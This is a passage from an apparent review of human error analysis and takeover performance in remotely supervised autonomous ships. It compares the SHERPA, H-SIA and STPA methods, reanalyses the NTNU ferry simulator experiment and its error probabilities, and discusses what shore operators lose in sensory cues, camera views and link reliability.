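| Selection | 60 | Wrong selection (33) |
| Communication | 29 | Information not communicated (18) |
| Information retrieval | 9 | Information not obtained (8) |

Nearly half of the predicted errors are omitted actions or checks. The next largest group is 89 errors in which the operator performs the right operation on the wrong object, such as changing the speed when the heading needed changing. Lynch rated 94% of the errors as unlikely and none as highly likely, but rated 77 as critical to the vessel's safety. Those ratings came from documents written by specialists on the system, and nobody had yet compared the ratings with errors in service.

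Lynch removed the errors that were both unlikely and minor, grouped similar ones, and proposed remedies for 46 key errors. Many of these remedies are prompts or more noticeable alerts. Each seems reasonable alone, but an operator who is prompted about every check they might forget could start to ignore the prompts. SHERPA has no step for testing this because it deals with errors one at a time, and Lynch acknowledges that it does not cover how errors interact.

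Lynch's table has no mistimed operations and only one mistimed check, even though taking control of the ferry ten seconds late could be as bad as not taking control at all. The table also has no operations in the wrong direction, although the list of key errors includes adjusting the speed or heading the wrong way. Lynch must have put that error under another heading, and may have counted late actions as omitted ones. A designer who relied on the table could wrongly conclude that the operator needs reminders rather than an earlier warning.

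Loss of the data link is also missing. Lynch explains that SHERPA covers only what the operator does with the system, and an operator can do very little once the link has failed. In that case, according to Lynch, the vessel would hold its position or go to a safe place.

### H-SIA: following the event and both partners

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) presented H-SIA, a method for analysing the operator and the automation together. It combines a diagram of how an event can unfold with a task analysis for each of the two.

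The *event sequence diagram* for the ferry begins with either one boat or two on a collision course. If there is one, the automation should avoid it. If there are two, the diagram branches on whether an alarm sounds, then on whether the operator detects the boats. Taking control and manoeuvring can each be adequate, inadequate or a failure. Every path ends in safety, a near miss or a collision.

The *concurrent task analysis* shows what each partner has to do for the event to end well. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) explain in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* that analysts keep splitting a task until each part involves only one of collecting information, making a decision or taking an action. This three-part model originally described operators of nuclear power plants. Analysts also mark tasks that run continuously, tasks that start only when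 an earlier task has a certain outcome, and *interface tasks*, which need something from another partner or supply something to it.

Thieme (2020) describes concurrent task analysis as "success-oriented", meaning that it sets out how the work should go. The analyst obtains the errors by turning each task into its failure. Cheng and colleagues did this for the ferry and arrived at seven:

| Phase | Operator's task | Predicted error |
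|---|---|---|
| Information | Keep monitoring the screens | Does not monitor them regularly |
| Information | Detect possible dangers | Misses a danger or detects it late |
| Information | Hear or see the alarm | Misses the alarm or notices it late |
| Action | Press the takeover button | Does not press it in time |
| Decision | Assess the risk of collision | Judges it wrongly or late |
| Decision | Choose a strategy | Has no proper strategy |
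| Action | Steer with the joystick | Steers badly |

Four of these are interface tasks, which depend on the automation. It must send data for the operator to monitor on the screens, sound the alarm for the operator to hear, and carry out commands from the button and the joystick. If the ferry's sensors fail to detect the second boat, the automation sends no data about it and sounds no alarm, and the operator sees an empty canal. The operator has still failed to detect a danger, but the analyst can trace the failure to the sensors and need not blame inattention.

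The list follows Cheng and colleagues' numbering of the tasks, so the operator takes control before assessing the risk, though many operators would surely assess it first. For simplicity, Cheng and colleagues also did not divide the alarm task, although an operator can hear an alarm and misunderstand it. For instance, an alarm that reads "traffic ahead" could draw the operator's attention to the boat that the automation has already dealt with.

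H-SIA can include more than two partners. Thieme and colleagues applied its task analysis to a planned 25-passenger ferry in Florø, Norway. The partners were the ferry, a crew in a control centre, and a safety supervisor on land who could reach the ferry by boat within minutes. The researchers worked out who needs which information during an emergency such as a fire. For example, the control centre has to talk to the passengers and call the emergency services while the safety supervisor is on the way. The result was a six-step procedure, though it covers only the tasks the researchers considered most important for risk.

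Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) argue in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* that analysts should explain why an operator would fail at a task by using performance shaping factors, which are circumstances that make errors more or less likely. Cheng and colleagues chose five of these factors: experience, boredom, task complexity, available time and advance warning.

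### Which latent causes each method finds

Suppose the ferry operation has three latent weaknesses. The message "stopped for traffic" is misleading, the speed and heading controls look alike, and a manager has recently given the operator another ferry to watch.

An STPA analyst is likely to find the misleading message, because it is feedback in a control loop. An H-SIA analyst could also find it if they divide the reading of the message into enough parts. A SHERPA analyst would probably predict that the operator omits a check, but might not discover that the message made the check seem unnecessary.

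SHERPA is the most direct method for predicting errors caused by controls that look alike, because its error list includes "right operation, wrong object" and the analyst has to consider it at every action. An STPA analyst would record a wrong command but might not think of the similar controls as its cause. Cheng and colleagues' H-SIA list would cover the mistake only under "steers badly".

The extra ferry is the hardest to find. It is not a step in the operator's task, so SHERPA cannot identify it unless the analyst extends the task analysis to managers, as Lynch suggests. In H-SIA it appears only through its effects, as greater task complexity or less available time. STPA is better suited to the problem because the analyst can include the manager as another controller. Assigning ferries then becomes a command that can be unsafe, and the manager needs feedback about the operator's workload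 to give it safely. But STPA can identify latent conditions high in an organisation only if the analyst includes those levels in the control structure. Neither STPA study included managers, and adding HFACS produced only one organisational cause.

The methods also differ in the effort they require. Checking all 421 of Lynch's operations against the error lists is slow, so a design team could apply STPA to the whole centre first, then use SHERPA only for the controls and displays on which the most dangerous commands depend.

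### How far the results depend on the analyst

The number of predicted errors varies widely between studies. Cheng and colleagues list seven for the ferry. By their count, the earlier task analysis in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* produced 22, and another of their own studies of remotely operated ships produced 190. Lynch's total was 510. Some of the variation comes from differences in the systems and tasks, but the totals also depend on how finely analysts divide the work, since "steers badly" could be counted as one error or a dozen. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

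Thieme and colleagues intended the rules for splitting tasks to make results comparable and reproducible. That is plausible, but the undivided alarm task shows that analysts can depart from the rules. None of these studies reports a test in which two teams analysed the same system separately. Such a test would take fairly little effort. Two teams could each list errors and causes from the same description of the ferry, and a third person could count how many appear on both lists.

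Judgements about causes are also inconsistent. Ramos and colleagues warn that different analysts may rate the same performance shaping factor differently, and that one analyst's rating may change from one occasion to another. Adding more experts of the same kind may not help, since they may overlook the same things.

de Abreu, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *Review of human error assessment methods*, use the term "completeness uncertainty" for things that contribute to the risk but are absent from the analysis. Human reliability methods often put a range around the probability of an error, but an error that nobody listed has no range. The problem is worse for autonomous ships because most projects are at an early stage and their designs will change. One way to reduce it is to involve the people who will do the work. Hoem (2022) did this in a qualitative study of a prototype interface for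 a passenger ferry's control centre, bringing operators' views into the risk assessment. Operators can describe habits and shortcuts that no design document contains, although they too have little experience of remote operation.

### Checking predictions against observed errors

A fair test of error prediction has to count false predictions as well as correct ones, because a long list will nearly always include the errors that people make. Suppose 100 errors are possible in a task and operators in a simulator make 10 of them. An analyst who predicted 20 errors, including eight of those 10, has done well. An analyst who predicted all 100 caught every error that occurred, but has not helped the designer choose what to fix.

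No such test exists for either STPA study. Hasbullah and Theotokatos say that their use of secondary data may limit the accuracy and practical relevance of their results, and the STPA-HFACS researchers call for empirical data and simulation. Lynch cites evidence from 1996 and 2002 that SHERPA is reliable and predicts errors well, which is a good reason to choose it, but this evidence is much older than the control rooms in question. Lynch also did not compare the 510 predictions with what operators did.

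H-SIA's predictions have come closest to being fully tested. Cheng and colleagues measured five of their seven predicted errors in a ferry simulator with 32 participants. The experiment can show whether people make those errors under the chosen conditions, but not whether the list is complete, because the researchers designed their measurements around errors they had already predicted. They also excluded failing to monitor the screens and missing the alarm, by requiring participants to keep watching and ensuring they could see and hear the takeover request. Those are the two errors one would most expect from an operator who has watched an uneventful crossing for hours.

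## Measuring takeover failures and turning them into probabilities

Designers need to know how often operators would make each possible error, and in what conditions, to decide which ones to spend money on. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate these rates, and Cheng and colleagues used their ferry experiment to produce some for remote operators.

### Human error probability

The basic quantity is the *human error probability*, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If operators get 200 requests to take control and respond too late to 10 of them, the probability of a late response is 10/200, or 0.05. Accident records rarely include the number of opportunities, but researchers using a simulator know it because they create the opportunities themselves.

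A single average hides the effect of conditions, so analysts adjust it with performance shaping factors, such as the time available or the quality of the display. Many methods start from a basic probability for a type of task and multiply it by a number for each factor. For example, if the basic probability of misjudging an alarm is 0.01, multiplying it by 5 for time pressure and by 2 for a poor display gives 0.1. This assumes that a poor display doubles the probability of error whether or not the operator is in a hurry. That is doubtful, because an operator who can work around a poor display given an hour probably can't do so in 20 seconds.

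### Why borrowed numbers fit badly

Engineers developed many of these methods for nuclear power plants, after serious accidents involving operator error. Cheng and colleagues point out that nuclear control room operators are always in charge, whereas a remote operator switches between supervising and controlling. A nuclear plant's error probability for misreading a gauge might still be useful in an ROC, but it is much harder to find one for failing to notice, after half an hour of calm, that a ferry has stopped in the wrong place.

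Accident data from conventional ships have a similar weakness, because the division of work between a ship's crew and its automation is fairly settled.

Some analysts have therefore relied on expert judgement. *A probabilistic model of human error assessment for autonomous cargo ships* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines it with THERP, a technique from the nuclear industry, to study emergencies on ships with nobody aboard. *Prediction of human–machine interface (HMI) operational errors for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Liu, Aydin and colleagues, 2021) uses the Success Likelihood Index Method, in which experts rate how favourable the conditions of a task are and the analyst converts the ratings into probabilities. The conversion normally needs a few similar tasks whose error probabilities are already known, and remote ship operation has hardly any.

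### The experiment in Trondheim

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) ran an experiment and reported the results in two papers. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, compared performance under different conditions. Cheng and colleagues turned data from the experiment into error probabilities. Because both papers use the same experiment, any agreement between them does not count as replication.

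The 32 participants, 27 men and five women, were aged 18 to 65. Sixteen were navigators with Norwegian licences, 11 of which were of the highest class, and the other 16 regularly played computer games. They supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Their screens showed the whole canal, a close-up of the traffic around each ferry, and a main view with the ferry's speed and messages from its automation. Participants took control by switching the ferry from automatic to manual on a panel and steering with a joystick.

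The critical event was the two-boat encounter used in the H-SIA analysis. The ferry travelled at 3 knots and began to slow when the first boat was 40 metres away. The researchers controlled the time available by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, it would have to start about 51 metres away to allow 20 seconds and about 154 metres away to allow 60.

They varied five performance shaping factors, each with two levels:

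| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Navigator | Gamer |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Task complexity | One ferry, fewer than 10 other boats | Three ferries, 15 other boats |
| Available time | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Warning from the automation | On | Off |

According to Veitch and colleagues, each participant dealt with a handover and then a takeover. Because the order was always the same, participants had more practice by the time of the takeover and had already seen the automation reach its limits. Comparing the two would therefore mix the effect of the alarm with the effect of practice. Cheng and colleagues use "takeover" for every switch to manual control, including those that followed a warning, and the figures below follow that definition.

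### Which factors made a difference

Cheng and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between groups are larger than chance would usually produce, and counted a p-value below 0.05 as significant. They measured takeover time from the moment the hazard appeared until the participant switched to manual control. They also recorded whether participants had detected the danger in advance, how far away the boats were at the takeover, whether the participant had a strategy, and how close the boats came afterwards.

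| Factor | p-value for takeover time | Other measures it affected significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | below 0.0001 | Distance at takeover, strategy, distance afterwards |
| Warning | 0.0072 | Strategy |
| Task complexity | 0.0353 | None |
| Monitoring time | 0.1561 | Distance at takeover, strategy, distance afterwards |
| Experience | 0.9937 | None |

Testing five factors against five measures makes 25 tests. If none of the factors had any effect, one or two tests would still be expected to be significant by chance. Ten were significant, so most of these effects are probably real, but the result for task complexity is less certain because it rests on a single p-value of 0.0353.

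Veitch and colleagues reached much the same conclusions. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without the decision support system. Monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is. The shares of late takeovers are more informative. A takeover was late if the second boat hit the ferry before the participant took control:

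| Task | Warning | Share late with 60 seconds | Share late with 20 seconds | Probable count with 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry | On | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| One ferry | Off | 0 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |
| Three ferries | On | 0 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |
| Three ferries | Off | 0 | 1 | 8 of 8 |

Giving participants more time was bound to reduce late takeovers, since someone who needs 30 seconds is late when given 20 and on time when given 60, even if they behave the same way. The experiment showed that 60 seconds was enough for everyone who had it, while 20 seconds was often too short. Most people probably need between 20 and 60 seconds for this ferry, but the researchers tested no intermediate value.

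### How many sessions are behind each share

Cheng and colleagues do not give the number of sessions behind each share, so a quarter could mean one session in four or ten in forty. The counts in the last column follow from other figures in their paper, assuming one session for each of the 32 participants.

The collision came before the takeover in ten sessions, and the participant went on to steer in the other 22. With 60 seconds available, the steering results are multiples of one-eighth after 5 minutes of monitoring and of one-sixth after 30 minutes. These fractions require at least eight and six sessions, or 14 in all, and any larger multiple would leave too few for the 20-second conditions. The other eight of the 22 must therefore have had 20 seconds, and adding the ten sessions in which the takeover came too late brings the 20-second total to 18.

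The two 25% shares must each come from four sessions with one late takeover. The other eight late takeovers then belong to the hardest combination, which leaves two sessions for the easiest. Equal groups of four would have given six late takeovers rather than ten. The same counts reproduce the three collisions Cheng and colleagues report after a takeover. They imply that 13 of the 32 sessions ended in a collision, and that the analysis used only one of each participant's two interventions.

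The shares are very uncertain because the groups are so small. The 95% confidence interval for the easiest combination is 0 to 84%, so "never late" could easily be luck. The interval for each of the two middle combinations is 1% to 81%. Only the hardest combination has a clear result, with a lower limit of 63%. Across all the 60-second sessions, none of 14 was late, and the upper limit is 23%.

Twenty seconds was therefore probably too short for most people supervising three ferries without a warning. It is less clear whether a warning would have been enough. With a warning, one takeover in four was late, compared with eight in eight without one, but the much lower rate comes from only four people.

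### Working the Bayesian network by hand

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Cheng and colleagues drew an arrow from a factor to a measure wherever the analysis of variance showed a significant effect, and filled in the tables with proportions observed in the experiment. They left out experience because it had no significant effect on any measure.

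They gave the two levels of each remaining factor equal weight. Suppose the operator has three ferries. Half the time there are 60 seconds available, and the operator is never late. In the other half there are 20 seconds, and the warning is on or off equally often. The probability of a late takeover is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.31.

With one ferry it is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.06.

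The complex task thus appears to make a late takeover five times as likely. Because the two middle shares are equal, the results for the warning are the same, at 0.31 with it off and 0.06 with it on.

The same calculation can estimate the likely causes of a failure. Averaging the two results above gives an overall probability of 0.1875 for a late takeover. Half of the cases involve three ferries, so the probability that an operator who took over late had three ferries is 0.5 × 0.3125/0.1875, or 0.83. Cheng and colleagues did this for cases where both the takeover and the steering afterwards fail, and got probabilities of 0.85 for the complex task, 0.75 for the missing warning and exactly 1 for 20 seconds.

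Given that last figure, an investigator who relied on the network would be certain that the operator had only 20 seconds. The certainty comes from entering "none late in 14 sessions" as a probability of zero. A simple correction is to add one imaginary late takeover and one imaginary timely one to each group before calculating the shares. If the 60-second sessions form one group, their late share becomes 1/16, or 6%. The four shares at 20 seconds become 0.25, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.90. Repeating the calculation gives 0.34 for three ferries and 0.18 for one, so the complex task now makes a late takeover about twice as likely instead of five times. Neither ratio is the true one, but the size of the change shows how much the original ratio depended on two people who both happened to be on time.

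The equal weights also affect the results. In the experiment, ten of the 32 takeovers (31%) were late, but the network's overall probability of a late takeover is 19%. It is lower because the network counts every combination equally, although the hardest one had more sessions than the others.

An operating company would need to weight the conditions by how often they occur on its own canal. If only one critical event in ten left the operator as little as 20 seconds, and the warning worked half the time, the probability with three ferries would fall from 0.31 to 0.1 × 0.625, or about 0.06. This is the probability per critical event, so the company would also have to know how often the ferry stops in front of a second boat to estimate collisions per year.

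### Taking over in time, but too close

An operator can take control before a collision and still have no room to manoeuvre. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were more than 15.4 metres from the ferry, the combined length of the ferry and a boat. At 5 knots, the second boat covers that distance in six seconds. A participant who had 20 seconds before the collision therefore had to take control within about 14 seconds.

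In the network, the probability of an adequate takeover is 0.20 with 20 seconds and 0.69 with 60. So even with 60 seconds, nearly a third of takeovers came when at least one boat was too close. Cheng and colleagues are right to separate the two measures, because a designer who looked only at the share of late takeovers would conclude that 60 seconds is safe. However, the 15.4-metre limit is a rule of thumb from earlier navigation research, and a small ferry might avoid a boat at a shorter distance.

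The part of the network that covers steering is weaker. It gives a 13% probability that the operator fails after taking control, or 39% if both boats came closer than the limit. By the counts above, both boats came that close in only two sessions. The participant who had a strategy avoided a collision, and the one without a strategy collided.

"Having a strategy" is a doubtful measure because the researchers asked participants about it in interviews, and people who have just hit a boat may be less inclined to say that they had a plan. The researchers also used interviews to find out whether participants had noticed the danger in advance, and none of the five factors had a significant effect on whether they had. Cheng and colleagues recommend more objective data for both measures.

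Eye tracking is also limited, because operators can look at something without noticing it. *Gorillas on a boat* (2023), which appears to draw on the same 32 participants, placed a gorilla among the simulated ferry's passengers. Half of the participants did not report it, although 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it. Eye tracking alone would have counted those 12 as having seen it. Missing the gorilla was associated with supervising three vessels, but not with experience or monitoring time.

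### Three ferries or more traffic?

The variable that Veitch and colleagues label "number of vessels" covers differences in traffic as well as in the number of ferries supervised. According to Cheng and colleagues, participants with three ferries also had 15 other boats to watch, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten. The participants with three ferries also had to switch the main view between ferries and decide which one needed help first.

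The late takeovers could therefore have come from the extra ferries, the extra boats or both. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed to test one ferry in heavy traffic and three ferries in light traffic. The distinction matters because an operating company can give an operator fewer ferries but can't do much about the number of boats in a canal. The experiment also tested only one and three ferries, so it can't establish an operator's "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

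Other evidence does suggest that the number of ships matters. Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, found higher workload with three ships than with one in separate simulator exercises. But higher workload does not always worsen performance, and they did not estimate the probability of a late takeover.

### Monitoring time and experience

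The researchers expected participants to stay alert for 5 minutes and to lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer period affected boredom but had no significant effect on takeover time. Monitoring time did significantly affect whether participants who took control in time then kept both boats at a safe distance. Surprisingly, the share who did so was higher after 30 minutes of monitoring than after 5. With 20 seconds available, it was 50% compared with 0%, and with 60 seconds it was 33% compared with 25%.

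These figures don't support Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that boredom reduces perception and situation awareness, nor do they show that boredom helps. By the counts above, the comparison is between five good results in 12 sessions and two in ten, and it leaves out everyone who took control too late. The longer wait may have given people time to learn how the ferry and the boats moved.

Half an hour is also short compared with a working shift, and participants knew that they were in an experiment and had instructions to keep watching the screens. The weak effect of 30 minutes of monitoring under those conditions does not show how well operators would perform in the sixth hour of an ordinary night shift.

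Navigators and gamers had almost the same average takeover time (p = 0.99), but this does not rule out an effect of experience. With 16 people in each group, the result is still compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction, which could matter in an emergency.

The task may also have given navigators little chance to use what they know. Moving a small ferry out of the way of a boat with a joystick is more like playing a computer game than planning a passage in bad weather or dealing with a fire. Kaarstad and colleagues found that some display designs were particularly hard for novices, so the value of experience may also depend on the control room. Cheng and colleagues propose testing the parts of experience separately, such as knowledge of traffic situations and skill with the interface. Until somebody does so, the experiment is weak grounds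 for hiring gamers without nautical training.

### From a canal ferry to a merchant ship

The 20 and 60 seconds apply to an 8.4-metre ferry that moves at little more than walking pace and can stop almost at once. A large cargo ship needs far longer to stop or turn, so its operator has to act much earlier. On the open sea, though, the operator usually has more time to act.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a 2025 survey by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, asked 47 master mariners about the times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The survey treated the call as a kind of takeover, because the master arrives without knowing what has happened and may have to take charge at once. On average, the masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In the most stressful case they could remember, they had needed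 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

Those averages leave a margin of five minutes, but some masters estimated that they needed much longer, up to 10 minutes in an emergency. At 18 knots a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes, so a slow response can use up most of the distance to another ship. The correlation between the estimates and the masters' experience was almost exactly zero. This resembles the result from the ferry, but these masters were reporting from memory, and none of them was a novice.

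The three minutes cannot directly replace the ferry's 20 or 60 seconds in the network. They include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console does not have to make. But the master can ask the junior officer what is going on, while an operator ashore may have only the alarms. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. Researchers would have to repeat the NTNU experiment with a simulated cargo ship and times measured in minutes to find out which difference matters more.

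### A model built on expert judgement

A model based on expert judgement can cover many more errors than a single experiment, which can cover only a few in one kind of event. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Dalian Maritime University and Liverpool John Moores University, built such a model in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*. The ships it covers still have a crew aboard, so it includes errors by both the crew and the remote operators.

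They began with a task analysis of how the crew of a traditional ship avoids a collision, and divided the tasks into the information, decision and action stages that H-SIA also uses. They then listed what could go wrong at each stage under remote control, and used expert opinion to complete the list. To rank the errors, they combined failure mode and effects analysis with the evidential reasoning and rule-based Bayesian network that Li and Yuen also used. Failure mode and effects analysis usually rates each failure by how likely it is, how severe its consequences are, and how hard it is to detect in time. The resulting level of risk cannot be read as a human error probability, because a rare but disastrous error can have the same level as a common but minor one.

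Zhou and colleagues found that poor coordination between operator and computer during the decision stage was a key factor, and recommended clearer interfaces. The NTNU experiment neither confirms nor contradicts this, because the researchers changed nothing in the interface except whether the warning was on, and measured decision-making only through interviews.

The two Bayesian networks look alike but need different checks. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs with axiomatic analysis, which checks that the output changes sensibly with the inputs. For example, the risk of an error should rise if the experts rate that error as more likely. A model can pass this test even if every rating is wrong. Because Cheng and colleagues' network starts from observed behaviour, its main weakness is the small number of sessions. Running more sessions would reduce that weakness.

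An analyst could also combine expert judgement with the experimental results. Suppose experts believe that a quarter of operators with three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning would take over late, and the analyst gives that belief the same weight as eight sessions with two late takeovers. Adding the experiment's eight sessions, all of which had late takeovers, gives ten late in 16, or 63%. If the analyst gives the belief the weight of only two sessions, the estimate is 85%. The appropriate weight depends on how well such experts have predicted operators' performance in the past, and there is almost no record of that for remote operation.

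## What the operator loses when nobody is aboard

When an officer called the masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues to the bridge, they could look out of the window, feel the ship moving and question that officer. A remote operator has only the sensor data that the link carries. The operator's commands travel back over the same link to a ship with nobody aboard to help.

Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, studied what crews now rely on aboard and what they expect to lose. Both work for ABB, which sells ship propulsion and automation. They visited Nordic vehicle ferries with battery or hybrid power, several ROCs and other centres ashore, a pilotage operator and a training academy. They watched people at work, interviewed them, and sorted the notes and transcripts into themes. Of the 44 participants,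 27 had a navigational background and 17 were engineers or technical experts. The study is good evidence of how experienced people work aboard, but weaker evidence of how operators will cope ashore, because many of the ROC arrangements participants described were still plans.

### Motion, sound and smell

Ship's engineers told Man and Persson that they use abnormal sounds and smells to detect developing faults before any alarm goes off. They can do this because an alarm normally goes off only when a reading passes a set threshold. Suppose a bearing runs at 60°C and its alarm is set at 90°C. At 80°C the bearing may already sound wrong to an engineer who walks past it every day, while the screen ashore shows a normal reading. The smell of burning insulation is another early sign, and an operator ashore would get it only if somebody had installed a sensor for it.

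Microphones and vibration sensors could replace some of this, and unlike an engineer, they work around the clock. Many merchant ships already leave the engine room unattended for part of the day while the duty engineer rests until an alarm sounds, so the fair comparison is often between an uncrewed engine room and one that somebody visits. Man and Persson do not report how many faults the engineers caught early, or how many minutes early they caught them. Nobody yet knows how large the loss is.

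Engine monitoring has had less attention than navigation, but *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) evaluated two systems intended to support situation awareness when people monitor an engine room from shore.

Navigators have a related skill called *ship sense*, a feel for how the ship is moving and how it will respond. In the doctoral thesis *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, Man (2019) explains that motion and vibration can tell a navigator how heavily the ship is loaded and how wind and sea are affecting its handling. Navigators can also check the instruments against what they feel. If a faulty sensor shows the ship leaning by two degrees when it is leaning by ten, a navigator aboard will feel that something is wrong. An operator ashore might notice a tilted horizon in the camera picture, but a stabilised camera keeps the horizon level.

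### What the camera leaves out

A camera has a fixed field of view and a limited number of pixels. If a camera covers 90 degrees with a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a six-metre boat seen from the side one kilometre away takes up about a third of a degree, or roughly seven pixels. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details of about one sixtieth of a degree, so from the bridge the same boat would span about 20 such details. The operator can zoom in, but only after suspecting that something is there.

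Distance is also harder to judge on a flat picture, particularly through a wide-angle lens, which makes objects look smaller and farther away. Radar gives the distance to most ships, but a small plastic boat may return a weak echo. Man and Persson's participants listed judging visual angles and interacting informally with nearby vessels among the things missing ashore. On a crewed ship, for example, someone on the bridge may respond to a skipper who waves.

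Operators can use a map alongside the camera, but then they have to look at both. *Foundation models on the bridge* includes five trials on the water in which operators in a control room took over a small vessel near a flag warning of divers. The operators found their attention split between map and camera, and asked for the camera picture to show the hazard's distance and bearing. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard. With one scenario and five runs, the trials offer ideas for designers but don't measure how much the split attention affects performance.

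Man describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much pilots value the view outside. Eight experienced pilots steered simulated ships along the river in Gothenburg and had a tablet that recommended speeds for passing under bridges. They used the tablet most when far from the bridge. As they got closer, almost all of them turned away from it and relied on their own judgement, the ordinary electronic charts and the radio, and they kept looking out of the window. The tablet had problems, including late data, so the pilots may have rejected a poor tool rather than screens in general. An operator in an ROC could not turn from the screens to a direct view from the ship.

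### Six ships on bridge equipment

One way to build an ROC is to put equipment that works on a bridge ashore. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, tried this as part of MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed cargo ships. They built a prototype on a complete bridge system and asked six men to supervise simulated ships with it. According to Man's thesis, each participant was responsible for six ships at a time and went through four scenarios of 20 to 30 minutes in random order.

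The main task was to avoid collisions using radar and the identification signals that ships broadcast. The researchers also set off alarms at planned moments, and participants had to decide quickly whether each alarm was false and recommend what to do. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud, answered a questionnaire about their situation awareness, and gave an interview after each run.

Some participants became so absorbed in one alarm that they missed a new one from another ship. The same thing happened in an earlier MUNIN trial with five participants. Man and colleagues also report slow decisions, too much reliance on the automation and the loss of ship sense. They conclude that reliable components do not make a control room reliable if its designers ignore how the work changes when it moves ashore.

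That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much of the trouble came from being ashore. The participants also had six ships instead of one, a job that was new to them and a prototype that gave only visual feedback. Man suggests that the lack of an audible warning may explain some of the missed alarms. If so, adding sound would help more than reproducing the ship's motion. The participants had difficulty with unadapted bridge tools ashore, but the study did not compare them with anyone doing the same work on a bridge. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in their literature review, *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, when they summarise the study as showing that these tools "reduced" situation awareness.

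### Late pictures and lost connections

The link delays both the picture the operator sees and the command the operator sends. Suppose a ferry approaches its berth at 3 knots, or about 1.5 metres per second. If each delay is one second, the ferry moves about three metres between an event and the response to it, even if the operator reacts instantly.

Delay also makes steering unstable. The operator pushes the joystick, sees no effect and pushes harder. Then both commands take effect, the ferry swings too far, and the operator overcorrects. People can learn to wait for each command to take effect, but waiting is difficult when the quay is ten metres away.

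Specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that, in their judgement, delays beyond about one second may become unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvring. It is unclear whether they meant the delay in one direction or both. The limit probably also depends on the ship, because an operator is less able to notice an extra second on a tanker that takes half a minute to respond to its rudder than on a small ferry that responds at once.

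A lost connection is a bigger problem. Man and Persson saw one during a visit to an ROC, and participants expected satellite and mobile coverage to vary along the coast. One visit can't show how often connections fail. A ship at 15 knots travels about 460 metres in a minute, so even a short break can leave the operator with an outdated idea of the traffic. The break may also be hard to notice, because a frozen picture of an empty sea looks much like a live one. A clock or a moving symbol on the screen is a simple way to tell them apart.

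The MASS Code, an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, deals with several of these problems. Under the Code, the operator should know the state of the connection, and the connection should keep its capacity after any single failure. Two satellite terminals on one power supply would not meet that standard. When capacity falls, the system should send the most important data first. The requirements for the connection should be set separately for each phase of the voyage, and the Code sets no maximum delay in seconds. This makes sense because a delay that is harmless in mid-ocean may be dangerous at the berth. The Code is not mandatory, so these provisions bind an operating company only if its flag state applies them.

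### Nobody to send

On a crewed ship, somebody can go and look at a problem. If a fire detector goes off in the engine room, a crew member can find out within minutes whether there is a fire, which saves a lot of trouble on a ship with many false alarms. The same person can close a valve by hand, restart a pump or free a jammed door.

An operator ashore needs a second instrument for each check that a crew member would make in person, and a motor for each action the crew member would take by hand. For fire, the Code calls for a means of confirmation that is independent of the means of detection, and for ways to track smoke and temperature in neighbouring compartments. These substitute for a person going to look. Designers have to decide in advance which compartments to monitor, and any sensor they omit leaves a latent condition in the system.

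In a survey by Wróbel and colleagues, no master mariner mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for being called to the bridge. Fire came up only when they described their most stressful call. A designer who asked seafarers only what they normally do could miss such rare events and end up with an ROC that is well suited to traffic and bad weather but not to fires.

Ordinary faults may matter more often than fires. The ferry operators Man and Persson visited had recurring trouble with automatic charging, including misaligned sensors and failures when the charger connected or disconnected. If the charger failed to disconnect from a ferry with nobody aboard, the ferry could be stuck at the quay until a technician arrived.

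The crew is also a source of information. Engineers at one shore centre told Man and Persson that they spent substantial time talking to the crew to work out what was happening on the ship. Operators of an uncrewed ship still need this information but have nobody aboard to ask.

### Rebuilding situation awareness

An operator who gets an alert may have been thinking about another ship, or about nothing in particular. The operator must first establish which ship needs help and who or what is controlling it, then find out where the ship is, what is around it, what the automation was trying to do and why it stopped, before predicting what will happen next and choosing a manoeuvre. In the five trial runs near the divers' flag, operators wanted the display to always show who was in control, and preferred a few words to a long explanation.

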